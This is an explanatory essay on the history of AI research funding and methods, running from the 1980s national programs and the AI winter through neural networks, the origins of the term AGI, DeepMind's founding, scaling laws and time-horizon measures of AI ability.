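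These programs competed less than their founders' speeches implied. Kowalski, whose ideas ICOT had adopted, held grants from both Alvey and ESPRIT in the mid-1980s. Evan Tick worked at ICOT in 1987 and 1988 on a grant from a visitor program that the US National Science Foundation ran with the institute, while DARPA was funding the American response to ICOT. Researchers in all these countries built on each other's work, so any advantage that one government paid for was likely to spread quickly.

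ESPRIT lasted longest, into the late 1990s, but AI was only a small part of it. AI teaching and research continued in Britain after Alvey ended. The University of Manchester, where Haigh studied computer science in the early 1990s, had four AI faculty and a degree specialization in the subject. It is unclear how much of this was due to Alvey, but Britain did not lose its AI researchers again, as it had after the Lighthill report.

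### Rivalry as protection

Rivalry with Japan was a strong motive for starting AI programs. Britain had abandoned its main robotics project in 1973, and a decade later its government funded AI largely because Japan was doing so. The 1982 review of British AI may have helped, but a review alone would probably not have produced a national program.

National rivalry did not keep AI funded once results disappointed. MITI's average yearly spending on the Fifth Generation project rose from about 2.7 billion yen in the first stage to 5.5 billion in the second and 7 billion from 1989 to 1991. DARPA cut its AI research in 1987, shortly before Japan's most expensive years and before anyone knew that the project would produce nothing to sell. If rivalry could have protected AI funding, it should have done so then. Americans were still worried about Japan. In 1987 the United States imposed tariffs on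 Japanese electronics, and American chip makers formed a consortium called Sematech, which the Pentagon soon helped to fund. The competition continued, but the money went to chips and supercomputers instead of AI.

MITI also closed Japan's project when its own long-term plan ran out, rather than following the Americans out of AI. Each government seems to have judged its program mainly by that program's results, even though fear of another country had helped justify the spending.

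This does little to weaken the no-control claim, because none of these programs gave its owner a decisive commercial or military advantage, with the possible exception of DART, which came late. The 1980s are stronger evidence about the near-term claim. If progress stalled well short of AGI, fear of a rival might not persuade governments to keep funding AI until progress resumed.

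## Research under other names, 1987–2012

In 1984, Drew McDermott described a worst case for AI that ended with researchers renaming their projects, and many later did. In the 1990s they preferred titles such as "informatics" or "analytics", according to *A brief history of AI* (2021). Companies had come to associate AI with hype and poor results, according to *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (2016), and vendors sold rule-based software as "business logic". The renaming makes the winter hard to measure, because counting uses of "artificial intelligence" misses work that continued under another name.

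### How deep the slump was

Thomas Haigh reports in *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM) that combined attendance at AI conferences fell sharply from its 1986 peak, reached its lowest point around 1999 and fully recovered only in the early 2010s. According to *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, the phrase "artificial intelligence" appeared in print less than a third as often in 2010 as at its peak, and its use was still declining. No Turing Award went to an AI researcher between 1995 and 2010.

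Each of these figures probably overstates the damage to research. By 1984 the main American AI conference already felt like a trade show, so some of those who later stayed away were presumably salespeople and investors. Turing committees often honor work decades old, so the gap in awards for AI reflects the field's reputation better than its output. Judea Pearl, whose 2011 award ended the gap, had published his main book in 1988. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 award for work on neural networks done partly during the gap.

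None of the three figures measures money. Haigh writes that AI grants became harder to get, which reduced opportunities for graduate students and postdocs. He has found no evidence that universities dropped their AI courses or that established professors left the field in large numbers.

The slump was not worldwide either. Shin (2018), in *Hangul and the “Spring” of Artificial Intelligence Research in South Korea*, counted Korean books and articles with the keywords "brain", "neuro" or "artificial intelligence" and found steady growth through the late 1980s and early 1990s. Government and industry funded the research. Computer scientists who had returned from the United States, mostly in 1985, led the country's first AI association. Its chairman, Kim Jin-Hyung, warned members against the exaggerated claims he had seen abroad.

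The Korean researchers worked mainly on getting computers to read handwritten Korean. The alphabet combines 14 consonants and 10 vowels into characters, many of which look alike, and some researchers turned to neural networks because people read such characters easily. In 1994 the Korean researchers hosted an international conference with 300 papers. Shin's keywords also match brain research unrelated to AI, and Korea started from a low base, but its case is still good evidence that American disappointment did not determine what other governments would fund.

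### Speech recognition by counting words

DARPA had treated speech recognition as AI in the 1970s, but IBM did not consider its own speech research AI. The company was losing business to makers of smaller computers and wanted new uses for its mainframes. Its speech group therefore depended on IBM's commercial plans rather than on AI's reputation.

Most language researchers thought that a computer needed knowledge of the world to understand a sentence. The standard example, credited to Anthony Oettinger, who had sat on the committee that reviewed machine translation, is the pair "Time flies like an arrow" and "Fruit flies like a banana". A reader who knows that fruit flies exist and time flies do not can tell that "flies" is a verb only in the first sentence. IBM's group, under Fred Jelinek, used statistics instead of this kind of knowledge.

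The main tool of speech recognition was the hidden Markov model. The computer has a recording, and the hidden part is the words that were spoken. In a simplified version, the model contains the probability that each word follows the one before it and the probability that each word produces the recorded sound. The program multiplies these probabilities for each candidate sentence and chooses the sentence with the highest result.

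When someone says "I ate too much", "too" sounds the same as "two" and "to", so only the word-to-word probabilities can tell them apart. The numbers here are invented for illustration.

| Candidate | Probability after "ate" | Probability that "much" comes next | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| two | 0.05 | 0.0001 | 0.000005 |
| too | 0.03 | 0.2 | 0.006 |
| to | 0.002 | 0.0005 | 0.000001 |

"Two" is the most likely word after "ate", but the next word reverses the choice. The probabilities come from counts, so if "ate" appears 1,000 times in a collection of text and "too" follows it 30 times, the estimated probability of "too" after "ate" is 0.03. Unlike DARPA's Harpy, which was limited to the sentences in its grammar, a statistical model can rank almost any sentence against the others.

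Counting word pairs requires a great deal of text, since a 5,000-word vocabulary has 25 million possible pairs. IBM's largest supply was the legal documents from its defense against antitrust cases. It had transcribed 100 million words of them into machine-readable form, or four words for every possible pair. By 1984 its system could reliably transcribe words from a 5,000-word vocabulary, though a mainframe had to work overnight on each sentence. By about 1992, statistical methods had replaced hand-written rules in most language research. By the end of the decade, people could dictate to a home computer with Dragon NaturallySpeaking, developed by veterans of the IBM and Carnegie Mellon speech teams.

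### Bayesian networks

Pearl's work remained within AI but replaced logical certainty with probabilities. His Bayesian networks contain a point for each uncertain fact and a link wherever one fact directly affects another. As evidence arrives, the program updates the probability of every connected fact.

This fixed a flaw in expert systems like MYCIN, which could count the same evidence twice. Suppose 10 percent of patients have an infection, and a test comes back positive for 90 percent of infected patients and 10 percent of the others. After a positive result, the probability of infection is:

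(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50 percent

If a nurse and a medical chart both report that result, a program that treats the reports as separate tests raises the probability to 90 percent. A Bayesian network links both reports to a single test, so the second report leaves the probability at 50 percent.

The winter changed what students learned under the name of AI. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig gave probabilistic methods special attention in their 1995 textbook, which soon became the standard introduction to the field. Haigh quotes Russell as saying that leading researchers from both the logical and the neural-network camps had adopted the probabilistic approach within a few years.

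### The return of neural networks

Neural networks had fallen out of mainstream AI long before the expert-systems bust. In the late 1950s the American military funded Frank Rosenblatt's Mark I Perceptron, which passed a 400-pixel image through 512 adjustable weights. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a network with one layer of weights could recognize only a limited range of patterns. By the 1980s the main AI textbooks left neural networks out or, in one case, dismissed them in two sentences. Neural-network research had gained little from the expert-systems boom, so it had less to lose when the boom ended.

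Extra layers removed the limitation, but researchers needed a way to adjust the weights in the middle of the network. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published an influential paper in *Nature* on one method, backpropagation. Backpropagation compares the network's output with the correct answer, then works backward to calculate how much each weight affected the error.

If an input of 1 passes through two weights, 0.5 and 2, the output is 1 × 0.5 × 2 = 1. If the correct answer is 1.5, the squared error is 0.25. A small change in the first weight changes the output by twice that amount, because the second weight multiplies it, while a change in the second weight changes the output by half that amount. Backpropagation therefore moves the first weight further. With a step size of 0.05, the weights become 0.6 and 2.025, the output rises to 1.215 and the squared error falls to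 about 0.08. Real networks repeat this with many weights and examples, and they apply a nonlinear function between layers because extra layers would add nothing without it.

Bell Labs researchers, including LeCun, began by applying the method to handwritten ZIP codes from the US Postal Service, and in 1996 the manufacturer NCR put their digit recognizer into its check-reading machines. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* quotes the journalist Cade Metz's claim that the system at one point read more than 10 percent of all checks deposited in the United States.

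Neural networks became more popular during the first years of the AI winter. In 1994 the professor who led Manchester's AI group counted them as the most recent of the field's three "islands of success". Their own slump came in the late 1990s and had a different cause. Hinton, quoted in Deep Dojo's *A Firsthand History of Deep Learning*, says that other machine-learning methods were easier for novices and did as well or better on many problems. LeCun adds that the image collections of the time had only a few thousand examples, so a large network learned them perfectly and then did badly on new images. Neural networks had read millions of checks, but this did not persuade other researchers that the method would work on harder problems.

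### Who paid in the lean years

Hinton moved from Carnegie Mellon to the University of Toronto in 1987. Haigh attributes the move partly to Hinton's opposition to computer scientists' involvement in the "Star Wars" missile program. According to the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a largely publicly funded organization, Hinton has said he came partly because it offered him a fellowship. Canada's science and engineering research council, NSERC, also supported him.

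In the University of Toronto's *In his words*, Hinton credits curiosity-driven basic research for the advances in neural networks and praises NSERC for funding it. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021) makes a similar argument about Bengio's laboratory in Montreal, which relied on public money. CIFAR's grants had no commercial conditions, similar to ARPA's AI funding in the 1960s.

In 2004 Hinton, Bengio and others persuaded CIFAR to start the Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception program, which Hinton led for ten years. LeCun joined, and the program's first summer school in 2005 had 28 participants (Sandusky 2024, *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*). CIFAR reportedly committed about $10 million over ten years, roughly a hundredth of what the Pentagon had spent on Strategic Computing. The official who recommended the program was reportedly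 a physician by training, while most computer scientists thought the idea was hopeless.

CIFAR publishes some of these accounts and benefits from them. It was not the only sponsor. Bell Labs had paid for the check reader, and Jürgen Schmidhuber led another group in Switzerland. But CIFAR brought scattered researchers together when few other organizations wanted to.

### How close the work came to ending

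Bengio recalls having to "twist my students' arms" to get them to work on neural networks in the late 1990s and early 2000s, because they feared that journals and conferences would reject their papers, as sometimes happened. According to Toronto Life, about ten students worked with Hinton when jobs and funding were scarce. One of them, Ilya Sutskever, recalled that they felt like outsiders with a rare insight.

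These recollections come from researchers whose approach later succeeded, and they may exaggerate their isolation. Neural networks had a chapter in the standard textbook and, from 1987, their own annual conference, so the idea was in little danger of being lost. Work on training networks with many layers was more fragile. Haigh names only four groups that led the development of new methods, in Toronto, Montreal, New York and Lugano. If two of them had stopped, the published methods would have survived, but the work might have been delayed by years.

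The work began to produce practical results in 2009, when Hinton used neural networks in a summer project on speech at Microsoft. According to Metz, whom Haigh quotes, Hinton and two graduate students matched within months a system that the company had been developing for over a decade.

In 2012 Hinton, Sutskever and Alex Krizhevsky entered AlexNet in the ImageNet competition, in which programs had to identify the objects in photographs. AlexNet trained on about 1.2 million labeled photographs, hundreds of times as many as in the collections LeCun described. It was a convolutional network, a design LeCun had pioneered that applies the same small sets of weights across the whole image, so the network can recognize a shape anywhere in it. With five guesses allowed to each program per photograph, AlexNet missed the right label about 15 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for the runner-up.

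The photographs came from another research group, and the graphics chips used to train the network came from the video game industry. This is one reason to think that others might eventually have revived the method.

### What the winter removed

The late-1980s winter ended symbolic AI's dominance and made the name "artificial intelligence" a liability. Haigh argues that the loss of faith in the old methods left room for new ones. That seems right, though IBM's speech work and backpropagation both predated the winter, and neural networks later had a slump of their own. The winter mostly helped newer methods by removing a competitor for students and attention.

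The two communities stayed apart even as neural networks succeeded. In 2011 the chair of the main European AI conference invited machine-learning specialists to join its program committee, and few were interested. From 2012 to 2018 attendance at the two largest machine-learning conferences grew about fivefold at one and sevenfold at the other, according to AI Index (2018), while conferences on symbolic reasoning grew little.

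This history counts against the near-term claim. The method that replaced expert systems was published by 1986, but it took 26 years to win a contest that changed most researchers' minds. It survived partly because it was cheap. Krizhevsky trained AlexNet on two graphics cards, and a professor with a few students could keep such work going on modest grants. Research that needs a large data center would be much harder to sustain through a collapse in funding.

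## Who kept the aim of general intelligence alive, 1990–2012

The statistical speech recognizers and check readers of the 1990s each did one job, and few of their builders said publicly that they were working toward general intelligence. The people who did declare that aim worked mostly outside universities and had very little money, but they relied on publicly funded research more than their reputation as outsiders suggests.

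### Why academics stopped stating the goal

Nilsson (2010), who had worked in the field for fifty years, writes in *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* that during the winter researchers made fewer bold predictions and turned to programs that would help people instead of replacing them. Companies and agencies wanted better databases, graphics, computer networks and word processors, and AI researchers grew content to add small pieces of intelligence to such products. When Nilsson proposed work on general-purpose robots in the 1970s and 1980s, potential sponsors sometimes asked what exactly the robot would do, and they were seldom satisfied when he said it was supposed to be general purpose.

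Haigh's column in Communications of the ACM quotes Rodney Brooks, a robot builder who took over MIT's AI laboratory in 1997, as saying that nobody talked any more about "replicating the full gamut of human intelligence" and that the field had made "a retreat into specialized subproblems". Brooks published the remark in 1991, in a paper he had written in the late 1980s, so the retreat he described began before most of the cuts. An American Heritage article dates it to the 1970s, when researchers who had reached dead ends began to limit themselves to single abilities such as vision. The bust probably sped up a change that the difficulty of the problem had already started.

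Some researchers also rejected the goal on principle. Nilsson discusses Pat Hayes and Ken Ford's argument that programs already outperformed people in many areas, so matching people was in some ways too modest an aim. They also argued that airplanes fly without imitating birds, and that the world already has plenty of people. Nilsson replied that employers would always want machines that cost less than the people they paid, and that scientists would keep building models of the brain to understand it. Barnett and colleagues later gave a similar economic reason for thinking that full automation is inevitable.

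Brooks (2018) wrote that human-level intelligence was probably the goal that attracted most researchers to AI in its first sixty years. This is consistent with his earlier remark, since a researcher could enter the field for that goal and still leave it out of every grant application. It means the goal had many more sympathizers than public advocates.

### The dissenters

In *From Here to Human-Level AI*, John McCarthy objected that researchers were redefining AI to fit what they could already do. He attributed this to slow progress and the demand for practical results. He thought the new definitions sometimes ruled out human-level AI, because they left people to do part of the work that a human-level machine would have to do itself.

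The part McCarthy had in mind was deciding what is relevant. The designers of an expert system such as MYCIN decide beforehand which facts it will consider, and he called this a "bounded informatic situation". People usually work without such limits. His example is an exam question that asks how to find the height of a building with a barometer. The expected method is to compare the air pressure at the top and bottom, but a student could also drop the barometer from the roof and time its fall, compare the lengths of two shadows, or offer the barometer to the janitor in exchange for the answer. A person grading the exam can see that all of these might work, but no designer could have listed in advance all the knowledge needed to judge them. In *From Where AI Is Now to Human-Level AI*, McCarthy added that the narrower definitions held back students in particular.

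Nilsson (1995) was more hopeful in *Eye on the Prize*. He thought AI was entering a period in which researchers would again build programs with general abilities, which would use specialized programs as tools, as people do. Specialized systems still dominated the laboratory projects he described fifteen years later, so his prediction was at least premature.

Marvin Minsky was the angriest, saying in a 2003 speech that AI had been "brain-dead since the 1970s" and accusing researchers of giving up on a fully autonomous thinking machine. According to the Kurzweil Library's *AI Founder Blasts Modern Research* (2003), he called "these stupid little robots" the worst fad, because graduate students were spending three years soldering and repairing them instead of making them smart. Brooks, who specialized in small robots, was then running the laboratory that Minsky had co-founded. Both men thought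 the field had abandoned its original aim, but each partly blamed the other's method.

Feigenbaum had not given up the goal either. In 2003 he called it "the manifest destiny of computer science". These men had founded the field or led it for decades, so they could complain at little risk to themselves. They also had little influence on the method that eventually worked. McCarthy believed that the best results so far had come from mathematical logic, but the companies that later pursued AGI relied on neural networks.

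Government sponsors retreated from broad AI systems, but not completely or permanently. DARPA described its "Personalized Assistant that Learns" program as the first broad research program in such systems since Strategic Computing. More than thirty universities and companies took part in its main project, CALO, which was meant to organize information and carry out tasks for military staff. DARPA did not call the program a search for human-level intelligence.

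### Futurists and mailing lists

Other people discussed machines far more capable than humans. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good had argued that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine better than people at every such task could design still better ones, causing an "intelligence explosion". Jack Schwartz accepted a version of this argument. In 1987, the year he began cutting AI research at DARPA, he wrote that if artificial intelligence was possible at all, early successes might lead quickly to machines of overwhelming ability. He evidently saw no conflict between taking that prospect seriously and refusing to fund the AI of his day.

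Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, wrote popular books predicting human-level machines. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge called the moment when machines surpass people "the singularity", and the inventor Ray Kurzweil made the idea famous with *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005. Nilsson found some of Kurzweil's predictions outlandish and noted that the idea had attracted much derision.

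Readers of these authors met online. The extropians mailing list, which dates from the early 1990s, brought together people who hoped that technology would extend human life and abilities. Its subscribers also followed the quarrels inside AI. One of them, for example, forwarded a news report of Minsky's speech to the list on the day it appeared (Spudboy100, 2003, *MINSKY Grumbles*). Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer who had been active on the list, later started a smaller one called SL4, short for "shock level 4", the highest level on his scale of how startling an idea about the future was.

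Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, who funded it at first, though Nilsson dates the founding to 2004. Yudkowsky initially wanted to bring about superhuman AI as soon as possible, but within a few years he came to think it would probably be dangerous unless its designers worked out how to give it the right goals. The institute had a handful of paid staff in its first decade. It reached a wider audience through its Singularity Summits, public conferences that began in 2006. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, became one of its largest donors.

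Other rich people besides the institute's donors were interested in the goal. According to the computer scientist Peter Kassan, newspapers across the United States reported in March 2005 that Jeff Hawkins, the inventor of the PalmPilot, had started a company to reach human-level AI through neuroscience. A wealthy founder could still get national attention for an aim that most professors had stopped putting in their proposals.

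### How AGI got its name

The researcher Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and can do essentially any industrial or military task that would otherwise need human intelligence. He was writing about the dangers of new weapons, and few AI researchers noticed the paper.

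Ben Goertzel, a mathematician who had run the New York AI startup Webmind until it failed in 2001, arrived at the phrase separately. Goertzel writes in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about AI with broad abilities at or above the human level. Their working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too provocative, so he emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not learn of Gubrud's paper until years later.

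Kurzweil was using "strong AI" for roughly the same thing, but Goertzel objected that the phrase implied all existing systems were weak, including Deep Blue, which had beaten the world chess champion. He also objected that philosophers already used it for the claim that a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. "General intelligence" had the advantage of recalling the *g* factor, the common ability that psychologists believe IQ tests measure. Goertzel admitted that no real system could be completely general.

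Ben Goertzel remembers the book *Artificial General Intelligence* coming out in 2005, but its publisher, Springer, dates it to 2007, and IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* gives 2007 as the year he popularized the term. He helped organize a workshop near Washington in 2006 and the first AGI conference in Memphis in 2008. Goertzel (2007) complained that there was "distressingly little research" on systems that could reflect on themselves, learn and adapt creatively, but mentioned several recent workshops on human-level intelligence at mainstream AI conferences.

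These groups did not agree on a test for AGI. *What is AGI?* (2013), published by the Singularity Institute after it renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists several, including whether a robot could make coffee in an unfamiliar house, whether a robot could earn a university degree, and Nilsson's "employment test", under which machines must be able to do the jobs people are paid for. Nilsson wanted to measure progress by the share of those jobs that machines could do acceptably. He counted manual work, so his standard is closer to Barnett's definition of AGI than to Brockman's, which covers only work on a computer.

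### Hutter's universal agent

Goertzel contrasted the systems he wanted with "totally general" AI, which he considered easier to treat mathematically. The main example of totally general AI is AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent rather than a program anyone can run. The German researcher Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 and developed it in Lugano, Switzerland, at the same institute as Schmidhuber's neural-network group.

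The agent repeatedly chooses an action and then receives an observation and a numerical reward. It is not told what sort of world it is in, so it considers every computer program that could have produced its observations so far. It gives shorter programs more weight, halving the weight for each extra bit of length. Ray Solomonoff, who attended the 1956 Dartmouth meeting that launched AI as a field, had worked out this way of favoring simple explanations. The agent predicts the future rewards of each possible action under every program, averages them by weight and picks the action with the highest average.

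Suppose only two programs fit the agent's experience, one 10 bits long and the other 12. The shorter one has four times the weight, so the agent gives them probabilities of 80 and 20 percent. If the first program is right, going left earns a reward of 1 and going right earns nothing. If the second is right, going left earns nothing and going right earns 5. The averages are:

Left: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8

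Right: 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.0

The agent goes right, even though it thinks the reward is probably on the left. If it finds nothing there, it discards the second program and makes its next choice with better information.

No computer can run AIXI, because there are infinitely many programs to consider and no general way to tell which of them will ever finish. It was useful because it gave "general" a precise meaning. In 2007 Hutter and his doctoral student Legg used the same idea to define an agent's intelligence as its average success across all computable environments, with simple environments counting for more. A chess program would score badly because it can succeed in only one environment. One weakness of the definition is that it measures an environment's simplicity by program length, which depends on the programming language. Hutter and Jan Leike showed in 2015 that a badly chosen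 language can make AIXI perform very poorly.

Hutter and Legg did this work at a research institute with Swiss public funding, so one of the period's most ambitious ideas about AGI came from an ordinary academic setting. Few mainstream AI researchers took it up.

### DeepMind

After his doctorate, Legg went to the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit at University College London. Hinton had founded the unit in 1998 with money from a Sainsbury family charity. There Legg met Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and video game designer who had become a neuroscientist. In 2010 they and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London with the explicit aim of building AGI.

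Few investors wanted to fund a company with no product and such a distant goal. Hassabis and Legg both spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco that August, which gave them a way to reach Thiel. Hassabis has told interviewers that when he met Thiel at a party, he talked about chess instead of pitching the company because he wanted to be remembered. Thiel reportedly provided about £1.4 million of the first £2 million. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who also gave money to the Singularity Institute, was another early investor. The £2 million was worth about $3 million at 2010 exchange rates, roughly a three-hundredth of what the Pentagon had spent on Strategic Computing.

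DeepMind's first well-known result built on several lines of earlier research. In 2013 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues trained neural networks of the same design to play seven Atari video games, using only the screen image and the score. They outperformed earlier methods on six games and an expert human player on three. Testing a single method on many different games is close in spirit to Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence. The method combined deep learning with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Mnih had been Hinton's student at Toronto, and researchers at the University of Alberta had built the software that turned the games into a test. DeepMind had fewer than a hundred employees when Google bought it in early 2014.

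The aim of general intelligence survived these years without much government money because it cost little to keep alive. People could write on mailing lists in their spare time, and a small conference or a doctoral studentship was cheap. McCarthy, Minsky and Nilsson would have kept defending the goal without funding. A funding cut probably could not have eliminated the idea of AGI.

Founding a company to pursue general intelligence depended much more on particular people. Without Thiel, DeepMind might have started later or had to promise a product. Its founders may exaggerate their isolation in their accounts, as the neural-network pioneers may in theirs. But some of DeepMind's early investors were also donors to the Singularity Institute, which suggests that the founders had few other sources of funding.

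Large companies could have taken up AGI as a goal without DeepMind. Nilsson's book describes STAIR, a robot that Andrew Ng and his students built at Stanford to do many household and office tasks, including unloading a dishwasher. They presented the project as a return to "true integrated AI" after thirty years of fragmentation. In 2011 Ng helped start Google's own large neural-network project, Google Brain, which began independently of Thiel's investment in DeepMind. Google would therefore probably have built large neural networks without DeepMind, though it might have taken longer to describe AGI as the goal.

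## Scaling laws and the case that progress is now predictable

DeepMind's founders could offer their first investors little more than an aim. Ten years later, companies training language models could show investors a graph of a model's error against the computing power used to train it. On logarithmic axes, the points lay close to a straight line.

Defenders of the near-term claim rest much of their case on graphs like this. They argue that the backers of earlier booms were betting on researchers having another good idea, and nobody could tell them what another million dollars would achieve. A company training neural networks can measure results with small amounts of compute, extend the line, and estimate the result of a much larger run before paying for it. If disappointment caused the earlier collapses, backers who can estimate results in advance should be much harder to disappoint.

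### The 2020 scaling law

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns by predicting the next one. Its error on each token, called the loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave that token. A model that gave the right token a probability of 50 percent has a loss of 0.69, and one that gave it 10 percent has a loss of 2.30. Researchers average the loss over a large body of text that the model was not trained on.

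Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers of many sizes on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The loss fell smoothly as they increased the number of weights, the amount of text or the compute, provided that neither of the other two was holding it back. For compute, the fitted formula was:

loss = (c / C)^0.05

Here C is the compute and c is a constant that depends on the data. The formula held while compute grew about 100-million-fold. Details of the network's design, such as how many layers it had for its size, made little difference, so a company could improve its models by spending more, without waiting for a better design.

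Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a fall of about 11 percent. The table starts from an illustrative loss of 3.00.

| Compute | Loss | Gain from the last tenfold increase | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | | 5% |
| 10 | 2.67 | 0.33 | 7% |
| 100 | 2.38 | 0.29 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 2.12 | 0.26 | 12% |

Each row uses ten times as much compute as the one above it and lowers the loss by a little less. Halving the loss would take about a million (2²⁰) times the compute. Kaplan and colleagues pointed out these diminishing returns themselves.

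"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) acknowledged that its trend had to level off, because language is partly unpredictable and no model can reach a loss of zero. Its formulas also contradicted each other at large scales, because the training recipe it recommended used so little text that the predicted loss would eventually fall below the minimum its formula for data allowed. The paper estimated that this would happen at roughly 10,000 petaflop-days (one petaflop-day is a day's work for a computer doing 10¹⁵ operations a second), give or take a factor of ten, and described that point as many orders of magnitude away. DeepMind trained its Gopher model in 2021 with about 6,700 petaflop-days, which is within that range.

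### The 2022 correction

Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, Gopher had 280 billion, and a model from Microsoft and Nvidia had 530 billion, but all three trained on about 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and concluded, unlike Kaplan and colleagues, that model size and training text should grow equally. Each should therefore increase about 3.2 times when compute increases tenfold. They traced part of the disagreement to the schedule that shrinks the steps in which training adjusts a model's weights. Kaplan and colleagues gave every run the same schedule and used the loss partway through to stand for a shorter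 run. This made short runs look worse than they should have, because a run stopped halfway through its schedule does worse than one planned to end there. Most of the earlier models were also very small.

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula with three parts:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which increasing N or D cannot reduce. The other two terms are the additional loss from a limited model, which shrinks as N grows, and from limited training data, which shrinks as D grows.

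Training takes about 6 × N × D operations. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the resulting rule of thumb as 20 tokens for each weight, which makes the total 120 × N². Gopher had used 5.76 × 10²³ operations, so the best model for that budget should have had:

N = √(5.76 × 10²³ / 120) ≈ 69 billion weights

DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher, which was four times its size, and the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG on a wide range of tests.

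Chinchilla is probably the best evidence that progress is predictable. One of the three methods that Hoffmann and colleagues used relied on training runs of at most 3 × 10²¹ operations, so they were extrapolating to a compute budget nearly 200 times larger, and Chinchilla performed as they expected. But developers had spent the previous two years building models with too many parameters for their training data because they trusted a curve that fitted its data well. That mistake didn't harm the field, since correcting it reduced the compute needed for progress, but an error whose correction increased the compute needed would have.

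### From lower loss to useful abilities

Investors pay for abilities, and no formula connects those to the loss that scaling laws predict. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that the connection still needed investigation. They compared the smooth fall in loss to economic growth, which is also smooth overall but doesn't show which technologies are behind it.

Late in 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, with figures that make the gap easier to see. It gives the loss of OpenAI's base models (models trained only to predict text) on a sample of the company's own code. The probabilities here are calculated from those losses, assuming natural logarithms.

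| Loss | Typical probability of the right token | Abilities that OpenAI reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| about 0.76 (a later model) | 47% | New results on open problems in mathematics |

OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year before the model with a loss of 0.76 began solving them. Pachocki writes that it was not clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. He expects further important abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be.

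A lower loss doesn't guarantee a more useful product either. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, judged OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than its predecessors but worse in many practical ways, and he kept using mostly a model from Anthropic. That is one user's opinion, but developers train every base model much further before release, and the base model's loss doesn't measure how well that training went.

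### When the curve went flat

By the end of 2024 some observers thought following the scaling laws no longer produced worthwhile gains. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* collected press reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all been disappointed by very large pretraining runs, in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI's planned successor to GPT-4 was better than earlier models, but by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. The research firm SemiAnalysis disagreed about Anthropic, reporting that the company's largest model had scaled as expected and that Anthropic had kept it back to help train a smaller model that was cheaper to run.

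OpenAI's figures support the pessimists, at least about OpenAI. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that little separates the base models of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost three years apart. In his reading, the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from the training that follows learning to predict text. In 2024, however, OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens, which may have hidden some improvement in the base models.

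Most of the later training applied reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method DeepMind had used on Atari games, to problems whose answers a program can check. The resulting "reasoning models" write out their reasoning at length before they answer, so they also use more compute per run. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress on several measures sped up when these changes arrived, though the changes came too close together for Epoch AI to cleanly separate their effects. Progress continued at its old pace on WeirdML V2, a set of coding problems that allows a model five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that reinforcement learning had not concentrated on such tasks.

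This episode weakens the argument that the field no longer depends on the next idea. For most of three years at OpenAI, the measured relation between compute and loss contributed little to progress, which continued because of a new method. Defenders can answer that overall ability kept rising even as the sources of improvement changed. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, lasted more than fifty years in the same way, as engineers replaced one technique with another. The comparison is fair, but it means the trend has depended on new ideas arriving in time, and nobody can measure in advance whether the next one will.

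### Time horizons

The best-known measure of AI ability comes from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes about half the time. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists estimates of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for OpenAI's first reasoning model in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

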